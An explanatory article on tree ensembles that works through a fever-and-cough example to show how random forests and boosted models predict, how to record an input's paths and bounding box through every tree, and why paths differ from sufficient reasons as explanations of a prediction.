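# Following one input through a tree ensemble, and what gain-based feature importance says about the model's decisions

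## How tree ensembles are trained and how they predict

A tree ensemble is a machine-learning model that predicts by combining the outputs of many decision trees, often several hundred. It works on tabular data, in which each column is a feature, such as age or income, and each row is an input with a value for every feature. The two main kinds are the random forest, which the statistician Leo Breiman set out in *Random Forests* (2001), and the gradient-boosted model, which Jerome Friedman set out in *Greedy Function Approximation* (2001). Both remain standard tools for jobs like fraud detection and ad placement. *XGBoost* (Chen and Guestrin, 2016), the paper behind a popular boosting package of that name, reports that 17 of the 29 winning entries published by the competition site Kaggle during 2015 used the package.

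A training algorithm builds an ensemble's trees from examples that come with the right answer, called the label. Because nobody writes the trees by hand, it takes some work to find out what they do.

### A single tree

A decision tree is a flow chart of yes/no tests. An input starts at the top node, called the root. Each internal node holds a split, usually a test of whether a feature is at or below a threshold, and the result sends the input left or right to the next node. The input ends at a leaf, a node with no test, and the number in that leaf is the tree's prediction. All inputs that end in the same leaf get the same prediction. An input's decision path is the sequence of nodes it visits, including the root and the leaf.

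When the label is a number, the leaf holds the average label of the training examples that landed there. Nodes higher up also have a node value, which is the average prediction over the training examples that reach the node. In a plain regression tree, this equals the average label of those examples. Only the leaf's value is used for the prediction, but the values above it show how the prediction changes as the input moves down the tree.

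To choose the splits, the training algorithm needs a measure of how mixed the labels at a node are. This is the node's impurity. For numerical labels the usual choice is the variance, the average squared distance from the node's mean. If node $t$ has $n_t$ examples with labels $y_1, \dots, y_{n_t}$ and mean label $\mu$, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(t) = \frac{(y_1-\mu)^2 + \dots + (y_{n_t}-\mu)^2}{n_t}$$

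For labels that are classes, such as "ill" and "healthy", a common choice is the Gini index, where $p_k$ is the share of the node's examples in class $k$:

$$\mathrm{Gini}(t) = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2$$

With two classes, the Gini index is $2p(1-p)$. Biau and Scornet (2015), in *A Random Forest Guided Tour*, interpret this as the error rate to expect from labelling each example at the node with the class of another one drawn at random. A node with 30 ill patients out of 100 has a Gini index of 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If the classes are coded as 0 and 1, the variance is $p(1-p)$, or 0.21 for this node. This is always half the Gini index, so the two measures pick the same splits. Entropy, a third measure, behaves much like the Gini index.

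Training begins with all the examples at the root. For each feature, the algorithm sorts the examples by value and tries a cut between every pair of neighbouring values. It computes the average impurity of the two groups each cut produces, weighted by their sizes, and keeps the cut with the lowest average of all the cuts tried. The gain of the split is the drop from the parent's impurity to this average, multiplied by the number of examples at the node. The algorithm then repeats the process within each of the two groups, and so on down the tree.

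This procedure is greedy, meaning that it takes the best split now without considering what that split makes possible later. There are far too many possible trees to search them all. Finding the optimal tree is NP-complete, according to the *Decision Trees* page of the software library scikit-learn, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. But a greedy procedure can miss splits that are useful only in combination. Suppose a label is 1 when exactly one of two symptoms is present and 0 otherwise, with all four combinations equally common. Splitting on either symptom alone leaves both groups half ones and half zeros, so neither split looks worth making, even though the two together predict the label perfectly.

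That is one reason not to stop growing a tree at the first unpromising split. Wright, Burk and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning in Epidemiology*, describe the usual remedy for a single tree, which is to grow it deep and then prune branches that add more complexity than accuracy. An unpruned tree can grow until each leaf holds one training example. It then fits the training data perfectly but may predict poorly on new data.

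### Two example trees

Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, use two trees small enough to check by hand. Both predict a score, which can represent a patient's risk of some disease, from two yes/no features, Fever and Cough. Each leaf holds a quarter of the training data, so Fever and Cough are uncorrelated in these data. Every label equals the value of its leaf, so the trees make no errors.

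Tree A splits on Fever first and then on Cough in both branches. It outputs 80 for a patient with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else. Tree B splits on Cough first and then on Fever in both branches. It outputs 90 for a patient with both symptoms, 10 for a patient with only a cough, and 0 for everyone else.

| Tree | Node | Share of data | Node value | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Root, splits on Fever | 1 | 20 | 1,200 |
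| A | No fever, splits on Cough | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| A | Fever, splits on Cough | 1/2 | 40 | 1,600 |
| A | Leaf: no fever, no cough | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| A | Leaf: no fever, cough | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| A | Leaf: fever, no cough | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| A | Leaf: fever, cough | 1/4 | 80 | 0 |
| B | Root, splits on Cough | 1 | 25 | 1,425 |
| B | No cough, splits on Fever | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | Cough, splits on Fever | 1/2 | 50 | 1,600 |
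| B | Leaf: no cough, no fever | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | Leaf: no cough, fever | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | Leaf: cough, no fever | 1/4 | 10 | 0 |
| B | Leaf: cough, fever | 1/4 | 90 | 0 |

The root of tree A shows how the last column is calculated. Its labels are 0, 0, 0 and 80 in equal shares, with a mean of 20. The squared distances from the mean are 400, 400, 400 and 3,600, so the variance is their average, 1,200. The Fever node below it has a variance of 1,600, which is higher than the root's. One child of a split can have a higher variance than its parent as long as the weighted average over both children does not rise. Here that average is 800, down from 1,200 at the root.

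The table also shows why the trees start with different features. On tree A's data, splitting first on either Fever or Cough leaves an average variance of 800, so the choice of Fever is a tie-break. Tree B's data add 10 points for a cough, which makes Cough the better feature for the root. Splitting on Cough first still leaves an average variance of 800, but splitting on Fever first would leave one group with labels 0 and 10 (variance 25) and another with labels 0 and 90 (variance 2,025), an average of 1,025.

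One second-level split in each tree looks pointless because both of its branches predict 0. In tree A it is the Cough split among patients without fever, and in tree B it is the Fever split among patients without a cough. Lundberg and colleagues explain in a footnote that they rounded the numbers, and that tiny differences hidden by the rounding kept the training procedure from pruning these splits. The splits have almost no gain, but they stay in the trees from here on because some importance measures count splits or divide by the number of splits.

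### Random forests

Single trees are unstable. Changing a few training examples may make a tree split on a different feature at the root, which changes everything below it. A random forest reduces this instability by growing many trees on varied versions of the data and averaging their predictions.

The trees vary for two reasons. First, each tree gets its own bootstrap sample. The algorithm draws examples at random from the training set, putting each one back before the next draw, until the sample is as large as the original. Some examples appear several times, and about a third never appear. These out-of-bag examples serve as a test set for the tree. Second, at every node the algorithm draws a random subset of the features and picks the best split among them. According to Biau and Scornet, the R package randomForest grows 500 trees by default and, when the label is a number, draws a third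 of the features at each node. When the label is a class, the usual advice is to draw the square root of the number of features. The trees grow deep and are not pruned.

To predict a number, the forest sends the input down every tree and averages the values of the leaves it reaches. For classification, it either picks the class that most trees predict or averages the class proportions in those leaves.

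A formula in Wright and colleagues makes clear why the second kind of randomness is worth having. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of one tree's prediction, meaning how much it would move about if one trained the tree again on fresh data, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the predictions of any two trees. The average of $B$ trees then has variance

$$\rho\sigma^2 + \frac{1-\rho}{B}\sigma^2$$

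Adding trees shrinks the second term but not the first. With 500 trees and a correlation of 0.6 between trees, about 60% of the single-tree variance remains; with a correlation of 0.2, about 20% remains. If one feature is much stronger than the rest and is always available, every tree will split on it first and the trees will be similar. Excluding that feature from the candidates at randomly chosen nodes makes the trees differ more.

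In Breiman's experiments, forests were much more accurate than their individual trees. On a letter-recognition data set with 26 classes, individual trees misclassified 19.8% of cases and the forest 3.5%. On German credit records, the figures were 33.3% and 24.4%. The random draws had made these individual trees less accurate, so a carefully pruned single tree might have come closer to the forest. Breiman also tried drawing only one feature per node, so that the algorithm chose only the threshold, and was surprised at how well it worked. On average, the error rate differed by less than one percentage point from that of forests with a larger draw. A forest may therefore split on a feature because it beat all the others or because the others weren't available at that node.

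### Gradient boosting

A boosted model grows its trees one after another, and each new tree fits what the earlier ones left unexplained. With squared error as the loss (the measure of error that training tries to reduce), Friedman's procedure starts by predicting the mean label for everyone. It subtracts this prediction from each label to get the residuals, fits a small tree to the residuals, adds a fraction of that tree's output to the running prediction, and repeats. In symbols, if $F_{m-1}$ is the model after $m-1$ trees and $h_m$ is the new tree, then

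$$F_m(x) = F_{m-1}(x) + \nu\, h_m(x)$$

where $\nu$, the learning rate, lies between 0 and 1.

With tree A's data and a learning rate of 0.1, a boosted model starts by predicting 20 for every patient. A patient with both symptoms has a label of 80, so the residual is 60. The first tree puts these patients in their own leaf with value 60, and the model adds a tenth of that, which raises their prediction to 26. The residual is now 54, so the next tree adds 5.4, and each later tree adds a little less. After 50 trees the prediction is within half a point of 80. All 50 trees have the same structure as tree A, so a boosted model can contain the same split dozens of times just because each step is small.

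Taking smaller steps can reduce error. In a simulation with 5,000 training examples and 11-leaf trees, Friedman measured error as a fraction of the error of the best constant guess. With a learning rate of 1, the lowest error was 0.48, reached after 15 trees. With a rate of 0.125, it was 0.32, after 146 trees. Lowering the rate to 0.03 brought no further improvement and took 855 trees. Friedman acknowledged that he did not know why shrinking each step helped so much.

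A boosted model's final prediction is the starting value plus the sum of the scaled leaf values, one from each tree. The 300th tree predicts a correction to the 299 before it, so its output alone tells you little about the label. In a forest, each tree predicts the label itself, and its output means the same thing wherever the tree comes in the order.

For classification, boosting usually adds up leaf values in log-odds and then converts the total into a probability, so each tree's contribution is in log-odds, not percentage points. Leaf values also need not be plain averages. In Chen and Guestrin's system, a penalty $\lambda$ pulls them towards zero. With squared error, the value of a leaf with $n$ examples is the sum of their residuals divided by $n + \lambda$, so ten examples with residuals of 60 each and $\lambda = 1$ give 54.5.

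### What there is to explain

A reader can understand a small tree directly from its splits. In *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles*, Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko (2025) fitted a tree with four leaves to the 2022 General Social Survey, with 4,000 respondents and 15,000 features, to predict household income. Four sentences, one per leaf, describe this tree completely. On held-out data, its predictions accounted for 28% of the variance in income (R² = 0.28). A boosted model of 500 trees, each six splits deep, reached an R² of 0.55, but each of its trees can have 64 leaves, so describing the model in the same way could take 32,000 sentences.

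The comparison slightly favors the ensemble, since a larger single tree might have done better than 0.28. Liu and colleagues also extracted ten rules from the boosted model that together scored 0.50. Those ten rules may be more useful to someone who wants to learn about income, but they are a new model and don't explain why the 500 trees made a particular prediction for a household.

That last question is local, meaning it is about why one particular input got its output. For example, tree A gives 80 to a patient with fever and cough, compared with an average of 20 across patients, and a local explanation divides the difference of 60 between the two symptoms. A global question is about which features the model relies on across all the data. The local and global answers can differ. In tree B, fever makes no difference for patients without a cough, who get 0 either way, but it adds 80 points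 for patients with a cough, and a single global score for fever has to cover both groups.

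## Recording the path of one input through every tree

To explain one output, you first need to know which path the input took through each tree. An input follows exactly one decision path per tree, so in an ensemble of 500 trees it follows 500 paths. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (Zhao, Toda and Kitamura, 2025) calls a sequence of paths, one from each tree, a path tuple.

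### The routing algorithm

Recording the paths takes the same computation as making the prediction, plus a note of each step:

```
route(x, trees):
    for each feature j:
        lower[j] = -infinity
        upper[j] = +infinity
    tests = empty list
    leaves = empty list
    for each tree:
        node = root of the tree
        while node is not a leaf:
            j = feature that node splits on
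            c = threshold of node
            if x[j] <= c:
                add (tree, node, "feature j <= c") to tests
                upper[j] = min(upper[j], c)
                node = left child of node
            else:
                add (tree, node, "feature j > c") to tests
                lower[j] = max(lower[j], c)
                node = right child of node
        add node to leaves
    return tests, leaves, lower, upper
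```

The algorithm returns three records: the list of tests with their results, the leaf reached in each tree, and a lower and upper bound for each feature. The bounds come from *Backward Compatibility in Tree-Based Explanations and Enhanced CART Algorithm* (Suzuki, 2026), which treats them as a single tree's explanation of its prediction and measures how much they change after the tree is retrained on newer data. Within one tree, each new threshold on a feature falls inside the interval that the earlier tests left open, so Suzuki's version overwrites the old bound. Thresholds from different trees come in no particular order, so the version above needs the minimum and maximum.

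With $T$ trees of depth at most $d$, the algorithm runs at most $T \times d$ tests. Setting up the bounds adds one step for each of the $m$ features, so the total number of steps grows as $m + Td$.

### Fever and cough in trees A and B

Take trees A and B as an ensemble of two trees that averages their outputs. Code each symptom as 1 for yes and 0 for no, so that every threshold is 0.5, and number each tree's leaves from 1 to 4 in the order of the earlier table. A patient with both symptoms then has this record:

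| Tree | Test at the root | Next test | Leaf | Leaf value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fever > 0.5 | Cough > 0.5 | 4 | 80 |
| B | Cough > 0.5 | Fever > 0.5 | 4 | 90 |

The output is the average of 80 and 90, which is 85. The leaf vector is (4, 4), and the bounds require both Fever and Cough to be above 0.5. Leaves are numbered separately in each tree, so the two 4s refer to different leaves. A patient with only a cough has the leaf vector (2, 3), with leaf values 0 and 10 and an output of 5.

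The leaf vector is the shortest record, but it is enough to rebuild the others. Only one path leads from the root to each leaf, so the leaf's number determines which tests the input passed, and the tests determine the bounds.

### The box around an input

The lower and upper bounds define a box, which is the set of inputs that reach the same leaf as the original input in every tree. Suppose a patient is 44. One tree tests whether age is at or below 50 and sends the patient left. Another tests whether age is at or below 30 and sends the patient right. To get the same two results, another patient must be older than 30 and no older than 50. A third tree with a threshold of 60 would not narrow this range, because anyone aged 50 or less also passes that test.

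In general, let $L_j$ be the set of thresholds on feature $j$ where the input went left, and $R_j$ the set where it went right. The box allows feature $j$ to take any value with

$$\max R_j < x_j \le \min L_j$$

If either set is empty, there is no bound on that side. An input inside the box gets the same result on every test along the original paths, so it reaches the same leaves. An input outside the box gets a different result on at least one of those tests, so it reaches a different leaf in at least one tree.

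Zhao and colleagues give an example of three boosted trees that classify loan applicants by income, race (coded as a category from 0 to 4) and age. An applicant with an income of 500, race code 1 and an age of 40 reaches leaves with values 0.85, 0.70 and 0.72. The box covers incomes from 300 up to 600, race codes 0 and 1, and ages below 50. Their intervals include the lower end and exclude the upper end, whereas Suzuki's do the opposite. The difference comes from whether an input exactly at the threshold goes right or left.

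Every possible input belongs to exactly one box, and all inputs in a box get the same prediction. This makes some questions about a whole model easier to answer. For example, Zhao and colleagues wanted to find the share of inputs whose classification could change if a sensitive feature, such as race, changed. Because a model has a finite number of boxes, their method can search pairs of boxes instead of pairs of individual inputs.

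Trees A and B have four leaves each, so there are 16 possible pairs of leaves, one from each tree. Only four of these pairs have a non-empty box, one for each combination of symptoms. The other twelve would require a patient to both have and lack the same symptom. Different boxes can also have the same output. A patient with only a fever has the leaf vector (3, 2) and a patient with neither symptom has (1, 1), but the output for both is 0. An input that leaves its box therefore always changes leaf in at least one tree, but its prediction may stay the same.

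### Software calls

The main libraries return these records under different names.

| Library | Leaf in each tree | Tests on the path | Output before conversion to a probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn (forests) | `apply` | `decision_path`, plus the arrays in each tree's `tree_` | Not needed, since forests average |
| XGBoost | `predict` with `pred_leaf=True` | Look up the leaf in an exported copy of the trees | `predict` with `output_margin=True` |
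| LightGBM | `predict` with `pred_leaf=True` | `trees_to_dataframe` or `dump_model` | `predict` with `raw_score=True` |

scikit-learn's *Understanding the decision tree structure* gives a worked example for a single tree with five nodes, which classifies iris flowers into three species. `decision_path` returns a table of zeros and ones that marks which nodes each flower visited. Looking up a flower's nodes in the arrays `feature` and `threshold` gives the tests it went through. The first flower in the test set has a petal width of 2.4, above the threshold of 0.8, and a petal length of 5.1, above the threshold of 4.95. It ends in a leaf where 97.4% of the training examples belong to one species. For a forest, `apply` returns one row per input and one column per tree, according to a copy of the source code on the hosting site GitVerse.

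XGBoost's *Prediction* describes an array with a leaf index for each combination of input, boosting round, class and parallel tree. With three classes, XGBoost builds one tree per class in each round, so 100 rounds produce 300 trees, and only a third of an input's paths add to the score of any one class. LightGBM, another boosting package, can export its trees as a table with one row per node. Each row gives the node's parent, so you can follow the path from the leaf back to the root.

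### Common mistakes

The best way to catch errors is to add up the leaf values, or average them for a forest, and compare the result with the library's prediction. If the two differ, the record is wrong or incomplete.

Missing values complicate the recording. If a patient's age is missing, the test "age at or below 50" can't be evaluated. Chen and Guestrin's system learns a default direction for each split. During training, it tries sending the examples with missing values left and then right, and keeps the direction with the higher gain. The routing code has to follow that direction, and the box needs the condition "age is missing" in place of an interval. LightGBM's exported table lists the direction for each split and which kinds of values count as missing.

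Splits on categories cause similar trouble. A model may test whether a region is in the set {north, east}, so the record needs a set of allowed regions instead of an interval. Code that only compares a number with a threshold can send inputs the wrong way at these splits. This will soon affect more users, because scikit-learn's *Version 1.10* (2026), the change log of a release still in development in November 2026, lists category splits as a new feature for decision trees and random forests. They are off by default, but from version 1.13 the library will detect category columns automatically. Coding categories as numbers avoids the problem but makes the splits harder to read. In the loan example, "race below 2" means the two groups that happen to have the codes 0 and 1, though it looks like a statement about an amount.

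Rounding can change the path of an input very close to a threshold. scikit-learn converts inputs to 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven significant digits. The 0.8 threshold in the iris tree is stored as 0.800000011920929. A petal width of 0.80000002 is above this, but it rounds to the threshold when converted to 32 bits, so the library sends the flower left. A script that compares the unrounded width with the threshold would send it right.

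In a boosted classifier, the sum of the leaf values is in log-odds. The loan applicant's three values add up to 2.27, which corresponds to a probability of $1/(1+e^{-2.27})$, or about 0.91. How much one leaf changes the probability depends on the other trees. Adding the third tree's 0.72 to the other two raises the probability from 0.82 to 0.91, but with no other trees the same 0.72 would raise it from 0.50 to 0.67.

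The sum also has to include the starting value, which XGBoost calls the base score. In the XGBoost forum post *`.predict` `iteration_range` unexpected behaviour*, a user trained a model for five rounds, predicted with each round separately, and found that the sum of those predictions did not match the full prediction. Each call probably added the base score, so the sum included it five times. The leaf values in LightGBM's table already include the learning rate, so multiplying by it again makes each tree's contribution too small.

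A record can include too many trees if the model was trained with early stopping, which ends training once the error on held-out data stops improving. By then, training has usually added some trees after the best round. XGBoost's scikit-learn and R interfaces predict with only the trees up to the best round, while its native Python interface uses all of them unless the user sets a range. LightGBM uses only the trees up to the best round by default, both for prediction and for export with `dump_model`.

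### Why a full list of tests is hard to use

A boosted model with 500 trees of depth 6 can apply 3,000 tests to a single input. An unpruned forest can apply more. According to the scikit-learn documentation, the computation needed for a prediction grows with the logarithm of the number of training examples. A balanced tree that gives each of 100,000 examples its own leaf is about 17 levels deep, so 500 such trees would apply around 8,500 tests.

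Printing every test on the input's paths does not explain the prediction. Age might appear 300 times with slightly different thresholds, and some of the tests are redundant. The list also doesn't show how far each test moved the prediction, so a test that changed it by 40 points looks the same as one that changed it by a hundredth of a point.

The box is much shorter, with at most two numbers per feature, but in a large ensemble it becomes too narrow to be very informative. If the 300 thresholds for age are spread evenly between 20 and 80, the nearest ones on either side of the patient are about a fifth of a year apart. The reader then learns that patients aged between 43.9 and 44.1 get this prediction, which is close to repeating the patient's own age. A useful summary has to give some tests more weight than others, which requires the node values along the path.

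### Using the path to judge a tree's reliability

Park (2026), in *Decision-Path Patterns as Tree Reliability Signals*, uses the node values differently, to decide how much each tree's prediction should count. In a classification forest, every node has a majority class, the most common class among the training examples there. Along an input's path from root to leaf, the majority class may stay the same or switch, sometimes several times. Park hypothesized that these switches indicate how reliable the tree is for that input.

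Park sorted paths into six patterns: no switch, one early switch, one late switch, a switch followed by an early return, repeated or late switching back and forth, and a small remainder. The experiments used 36 two-class data sets and forests of 300 trees. About 54% of paths had no switch, and the trees were right on 91.7% of them. On paths with one late switch, the trees were right only 41.1% of the time.

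Most of that gap is misleading. The majority class at the root is nearly always the more common class in the data, so a path without a switch almost always ends in a prediction of that class. Only about 23,000 of the 20.6 million paths without a switch ended in a prediction of the rarer class. The patterns also differ in how often the rest of the forest agrees with the tree. When Park compared only predictions to which the whole forest gave similar probabilities, the gap between the best and worst patterns shrank to between two and four percentage points.

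Separating the predictions by class as well widened the gap again where the forest was close to evenly split. When the forest gave a probability between 40% and 60%, the most and least accurate patterns were 23 points apart for trees predicting the common class and 20 points apart for trees predicting the rarer one. However, one end of each gap comes from a very rare kind of path, either a late switch to the common class or an unswitched path to the rarer class. Together, these paths make up about 28,000 of 37 million cases, so the differences between ordinary paths are probably smaller. The best pattern also varied between data sets.

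Park therefore estimates the weights separately for each data set. If $s$ is the forest's probability for the class that a tree predicts, grouped into ten bands, the tree's weight for an input is

$$w = \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid s,\ \text{pattern},\ \text{class})}{P(\text{correct} \mid s,\ \text{class})}$$

A weight above 1 means trees with this pattern are right more often than other trees that predict the same class with similar support. Park estimated these probabilities by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a forest on part of the training data and checks it on the rest. Combinations with fewer than 30 cases got a weight of 1.

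Over 30 random splits of each data set into training and test data, the weighted forests were on average 0.26 percentage points more accurate than ordinary ones. They did better on 29 data sets, the same on two and worse on five. A simpler scheme that gave less weight to paths with more switches slightly reduced average accuracy. It also missed more cases of the rarer class, by over 0.2 percentage points on 30 of the 36 data sets, as one would expect if switches mainly indicate the predicted class.

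Because Park developed the method on 17 of the data sets, the other 19 are a fairer test. The average gain on those 19 was almost the same, 0.27 points, but two data sets account for about three quarters of the total. The median gain was only 0.05 points. The largest was 2.73 points, on records of breast masses found by mammography. Large gains occurred where many inputs fell near an even split and the patterns differed in accuracy on those inputs. Park's measure of these two conditions correlated at 0.84 with the gain across the 36 data sets. Computing it requires only the trained forest and its out-of-bag examples.

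## Whether the path is the reason for the prediction

It is common to treat an input's path through a tree as the explanation of its prediction. *Optimizing Local Explanations in Private Tree Ensembles* (2026) does so by definition: the path from the root to a leaf "constitutes its explanation". Suzuki takes much the same view of the box of bounds that a path defines. The argument behind this view has three premises:

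1. The input passed every test on the path.
2. Every other input that passes those tests gets the same prediction.
3. The guarantee needs every one of those tests and would fail without any of them.

If all three hold, the path contains everything that settles the prediction and nothing else, so it seems fair to call it the reason.

A path is a record of the tests the input passed, so the first premise is true by construction. The second is true because all inputs that end in a leaf get that leaf's value. But the claim that every test is needed is often false. For example, in tree A, the path for a patient with a fever and no cough tests Fever, then Cough, and ends in a leaf with value 0. If we treat the rounded leaf values as exact, patients without a cough get 0 whether or not they have a fever, so the Fever test made no difference to this patient's output.

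### Sufficient reasons

The alternative is to look for the feature values that guarantee the output. Let $f$ be the model and $x$ the input. A set of features $S$ guarantees the prediction if

$$f(z) = f(x) \quad \text{for every input } z \text{ with } z_j = x_j \text{ for all } j \in S$$

A sufficient reason is a set that guarantees the prediction and stops doing so if you remove any feature from it. Some researchers call it an abductive explanation. In tree A, the paths and sufficient reasons compare as follows:

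| Patient | Tests on the path | Output | Sufficient reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither symptom | No fever, no cough | 0 | "No fever" or "no cough" |
| Cough only | No fever, cough | 0 | "No fever" |
| Fever only | Fever, no cough | 0 | "No cough" |
| Both symptoms | Fever, cough | 80 | "Fever and cough" |

Only the patient with both symptoms has a path without a redundant test. For the patient with neither symptom, there are two sufficient reasons for the prediction, and the model's outputs give no basis for choosing between them.

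Sufficient reasons also depend on what counts as the prediction. Suppose a hospital averages trees A and B and raises an alarm when the result is above 50. A patient with a cough but no fever gets 5. Guaranteeing exactly 5 requires both facts, since adding a fever would raise the output to 85 and removing the cough would lower it to 0. But "no fever" alone rules out the alarm, because patients without a fever get either 0 or 5, even though both trees also test Cough for this patient. In a boosted model with hundreds of trees, almost any change of leaf changes the sum slightly, so guaranteeing the exact output could require fixing nearly every feature. Research on sufficient reasons therefore mostly concerns the predicted class.

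### Redundant tests in single trees

For a single tree, a sufficient reason is easy to find. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) gives several methods. The simplest method first lists, for every leaf with a different prediction, the features whose values keep the input from reaching that leaf. Any set of features that guarantees the prediction has to include at least one from each list. The method therefore starts with all the listed features and goes through them one at a time, dropping each one unless that would leave a list with none.

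In tree A, only the leaf for patients with both symptoms has a different output from the rest. The patient with only a fever doesn't reach that leaf because they have no cough, so "no cough" is the sufficient reason for their prediction. The patient with neither symptom differs from that leaf on both features, so either "no fever" or "no cough" is sufficient on its own.

Izza and colleagues measured how often paths contain unnecessary features, using 67 public data sets and two programs for training trees. On average, 32.1% of paths had at least one unnecessary feature in trees from IAI, a program designed to produce interpretable trees, and 46.9% did in trees from an older program, ITI. The IAI trees were at most six levels deep. In the 30 data sets for which the paper gives details, on average between 17% and 45% of the features in such paths in the IAI trees were unnecessary, which is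 usually only one or two features per path.

Deep trees had much more redundancy. In a tree trained on thyroid data, one path had 40 tests, but its sufficient reasons had only five or six features. Part of this difference may come from repeated tests of the same feature, which ITI's trees often contain. In a shallow tree for recognizing the 26 letters of the alphabet, only 1% of the paths were redundant. With so many classes, the two sides of a split are perhaps less likely to lead to the same prediction.

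Better training doesn't remove the problem. Four of the trees came from programs that search for the best small tree instead of choosing splits greedily, and between 55% and 75% of their paths were redundant. For some functions, redundancy is unavoidable. Suppose a tree has to predict whether a patient has at least one of $m$ symptoms. Whichever symptom it tests first, a "yes" settles the prediction and a "no" leaves the same problem with one symptom fewer. A patient who has only the last symptom tested goes through all $m$ tests, although that symptom alone guarantees the prediction. This is true for any order of tests, so every tree that computes the function has such a path.

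Redundant tests can mislead someone who reads the path as a list of reasons. One of the paper's examples is a published tree that predicts whether a person will reoffend. For a 20-year-old with two prior offences and no juvenile crimes, the tree tests all three features and predicts reoffending. It would make the same prediction if the person had juvenile crimes, so listing "no juvenile crimes" as a reason would be unnecessary, and also odd.

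A sufficient reason can even lie entirely outside the path. Another tree predicts the outcome of tic-tac-toe games from the positions of the X's. For a board with an X in every corner but not in the center, the path tests the center, the top left and the bottom left. The two left corners guarantee the prediction, but so do the two right corners, which the path never tests. The path always contains at least one sufficient reason but may not contain all of them.

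### Different trees that compute the same function

Another problem with paths is that two trees can apply different tests and still give the same prediction for every possible input. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025) calls this predictive equivalence. For example, suppose a small version of tree A tests Fever first and predicts 0 if the answer is no, and another tree does the same with Cough. Both predict 80 for patients with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else. For a patient with neither symptom, the path is "no fever" in the first tree and "no cough" in the second. If the path were the reason for the prediction, two models with identical outputs would have different reasons for them. Sufficient reasons don't have this problem, because they depend only on the outputs.

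Fever comes first in tree A only because of a tie-break, but the order matters when data are missing. If nobody recorded whether a patient has a fever, tree A can't continue, even if the patient is known to have no cough and the prediction must therefore be 0.

Different trees often compute the same function. McTavish and colleagues collected all the small trees that came close to the best possible score on four data sets. For COMPAS, a data set about rearrest after release from prison, there were on average 12,785 such trees but only 2,135 different functions, or about six trees per function. On data about who accepts a coupon, 666 trees computed 55 functions.

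Their method rewrites each tree as a minimal logical formula and compares the formulas. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, proved that this can take exponential time and that a faster check exists. Two trees can be compared quickly by checking every pair of leaves, one from each tree. The trees are equivalent unless some input could reach both leaves of a pair whose predictions differ. Two trees with 64 leaves each have only 4,096 pairs.

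### Why ensembles are harder

With 500 such trees, there are $64^{500}$ ways to pick one leaf from each, a number with about 900 digits. Most of these combinations contradict themselves, but nobody knows a method that is guaranteed to sort through them quickly. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, compare how hard several questions are for one tree and for an ensemble:

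| Question | Single tree | Tree ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Does a given set of features guarantee the prediction? | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Can changing at most $d$ features change the prediction? | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Do any $d$ or fewer features guarantee the prediction? | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete |

Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. For a coNP-complete problem, a counterexample is easy to check, but no known method can always rule out counterexamples in polynomial time. Problems that are $\Sigma_2^P$-complete are probably harder still. The problem in the last row is to find the fewest possible features, which is hard even for one tree. Dropping features one at a time is fast because it stops at a set from which no more features can be dropped, though a different set might be smaller.

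The hardness of the first question follows from a problem in logic. Consider a formula that is true if at least one of $m$ conditions holds, where each condition combines three yes/no features, such as "fever and cough and no rash". Deciding whether such a formula is true for every input is coNP-complete. Now turn the formula into a forest:

1. For each condition, build a tree that votes 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Three splits are enough.
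2. Add $m-1$ trees that always vote 1.
3. Let the majority decide. There are $2m-1$ trees, so a majority is $m$ votes.

The constant trees are one vote short of a majority, so the forest predicts 1 exactly when at least one condition holds. For an input with prediction 1, the empty set of features guarantees that prediction only if the formula is true for every input. A fast way to check sufficient reasons in forests would therefore also solve the logic problem.

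Using fewer trees helps, but using smaller ones doesn't remove the hardness, since no tree in this forest has more than three splits. With two or three trees, a computer can check every combination of leaves, and Bassan and colleagues show that several of the questions can be answered in polynomial time when the number of trees is small. In trees A and B, a patient without a fever can reach only two of the 16 pairs of leaves, with outputs of 0 and 5, which proves that "no fever" rules out the alarm. Finding the smallest reason is still hard with few trees, because it is hard for even one.

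### Explanations for ensembles in practice

These results are about the worst case, and real models can be easier. In *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023), finding an explanation for forests of 100 trees, each between three and ten levels deep, took a few seconds on average for most data sets.

Explaining predictions is still slow for larger problems. *Efficient Explanations for Rule Ensembles* (Hu, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2026) reports that the leading method needed over 3,000 seconds on average to explain one prediction of a boosted model for MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. The method starts with all the features and tries to drop each in turn. Each time, a solver must check whether each other class could now win. With 784 pixels and nine other digits, that can mean about 7,000 solver calls. Hu and colleagues instead replace the trees with a weighted list of if-then rules,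 which cut the time to about 1,000 seconds for their more accurate models and 25 seconds for less accurate ones.

A sufficient reason may also be too specific to be useful. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2025), in *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles*, give the example of a model that predicts a high risk of disease for anyone aged at least 60 who weighs at least 80 kg. For a patient who is 65 and weighs 85 kg, the sufficient reason is "age 65 and weight 85", which does not cover a patient who is 66. Their method widens each value to an interval and looks for the explanation that covers the largest part of the input space. In this example, the intervals are 60 to 80 for age and 80 to 150 kg for weight, with both upper limits set by the highest values the example allows. They cover a third of the age range and 70% of the weight range, or about 23% of all combinations.

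To find this region in an ensemble, the method takes the largest region around the input that contains no known counterexample, then searches it for an input that the ensemble assigns to a different class. If it finds one, it adds that input to the known counterexamples and repeats both steps. If there is none, the region is valid and no valid region is larger. The result can be much wider than the box around the input's paths, because inputs in the box must reach the same leaf in every tree, while inputs in this region only need to get the same predicted class.

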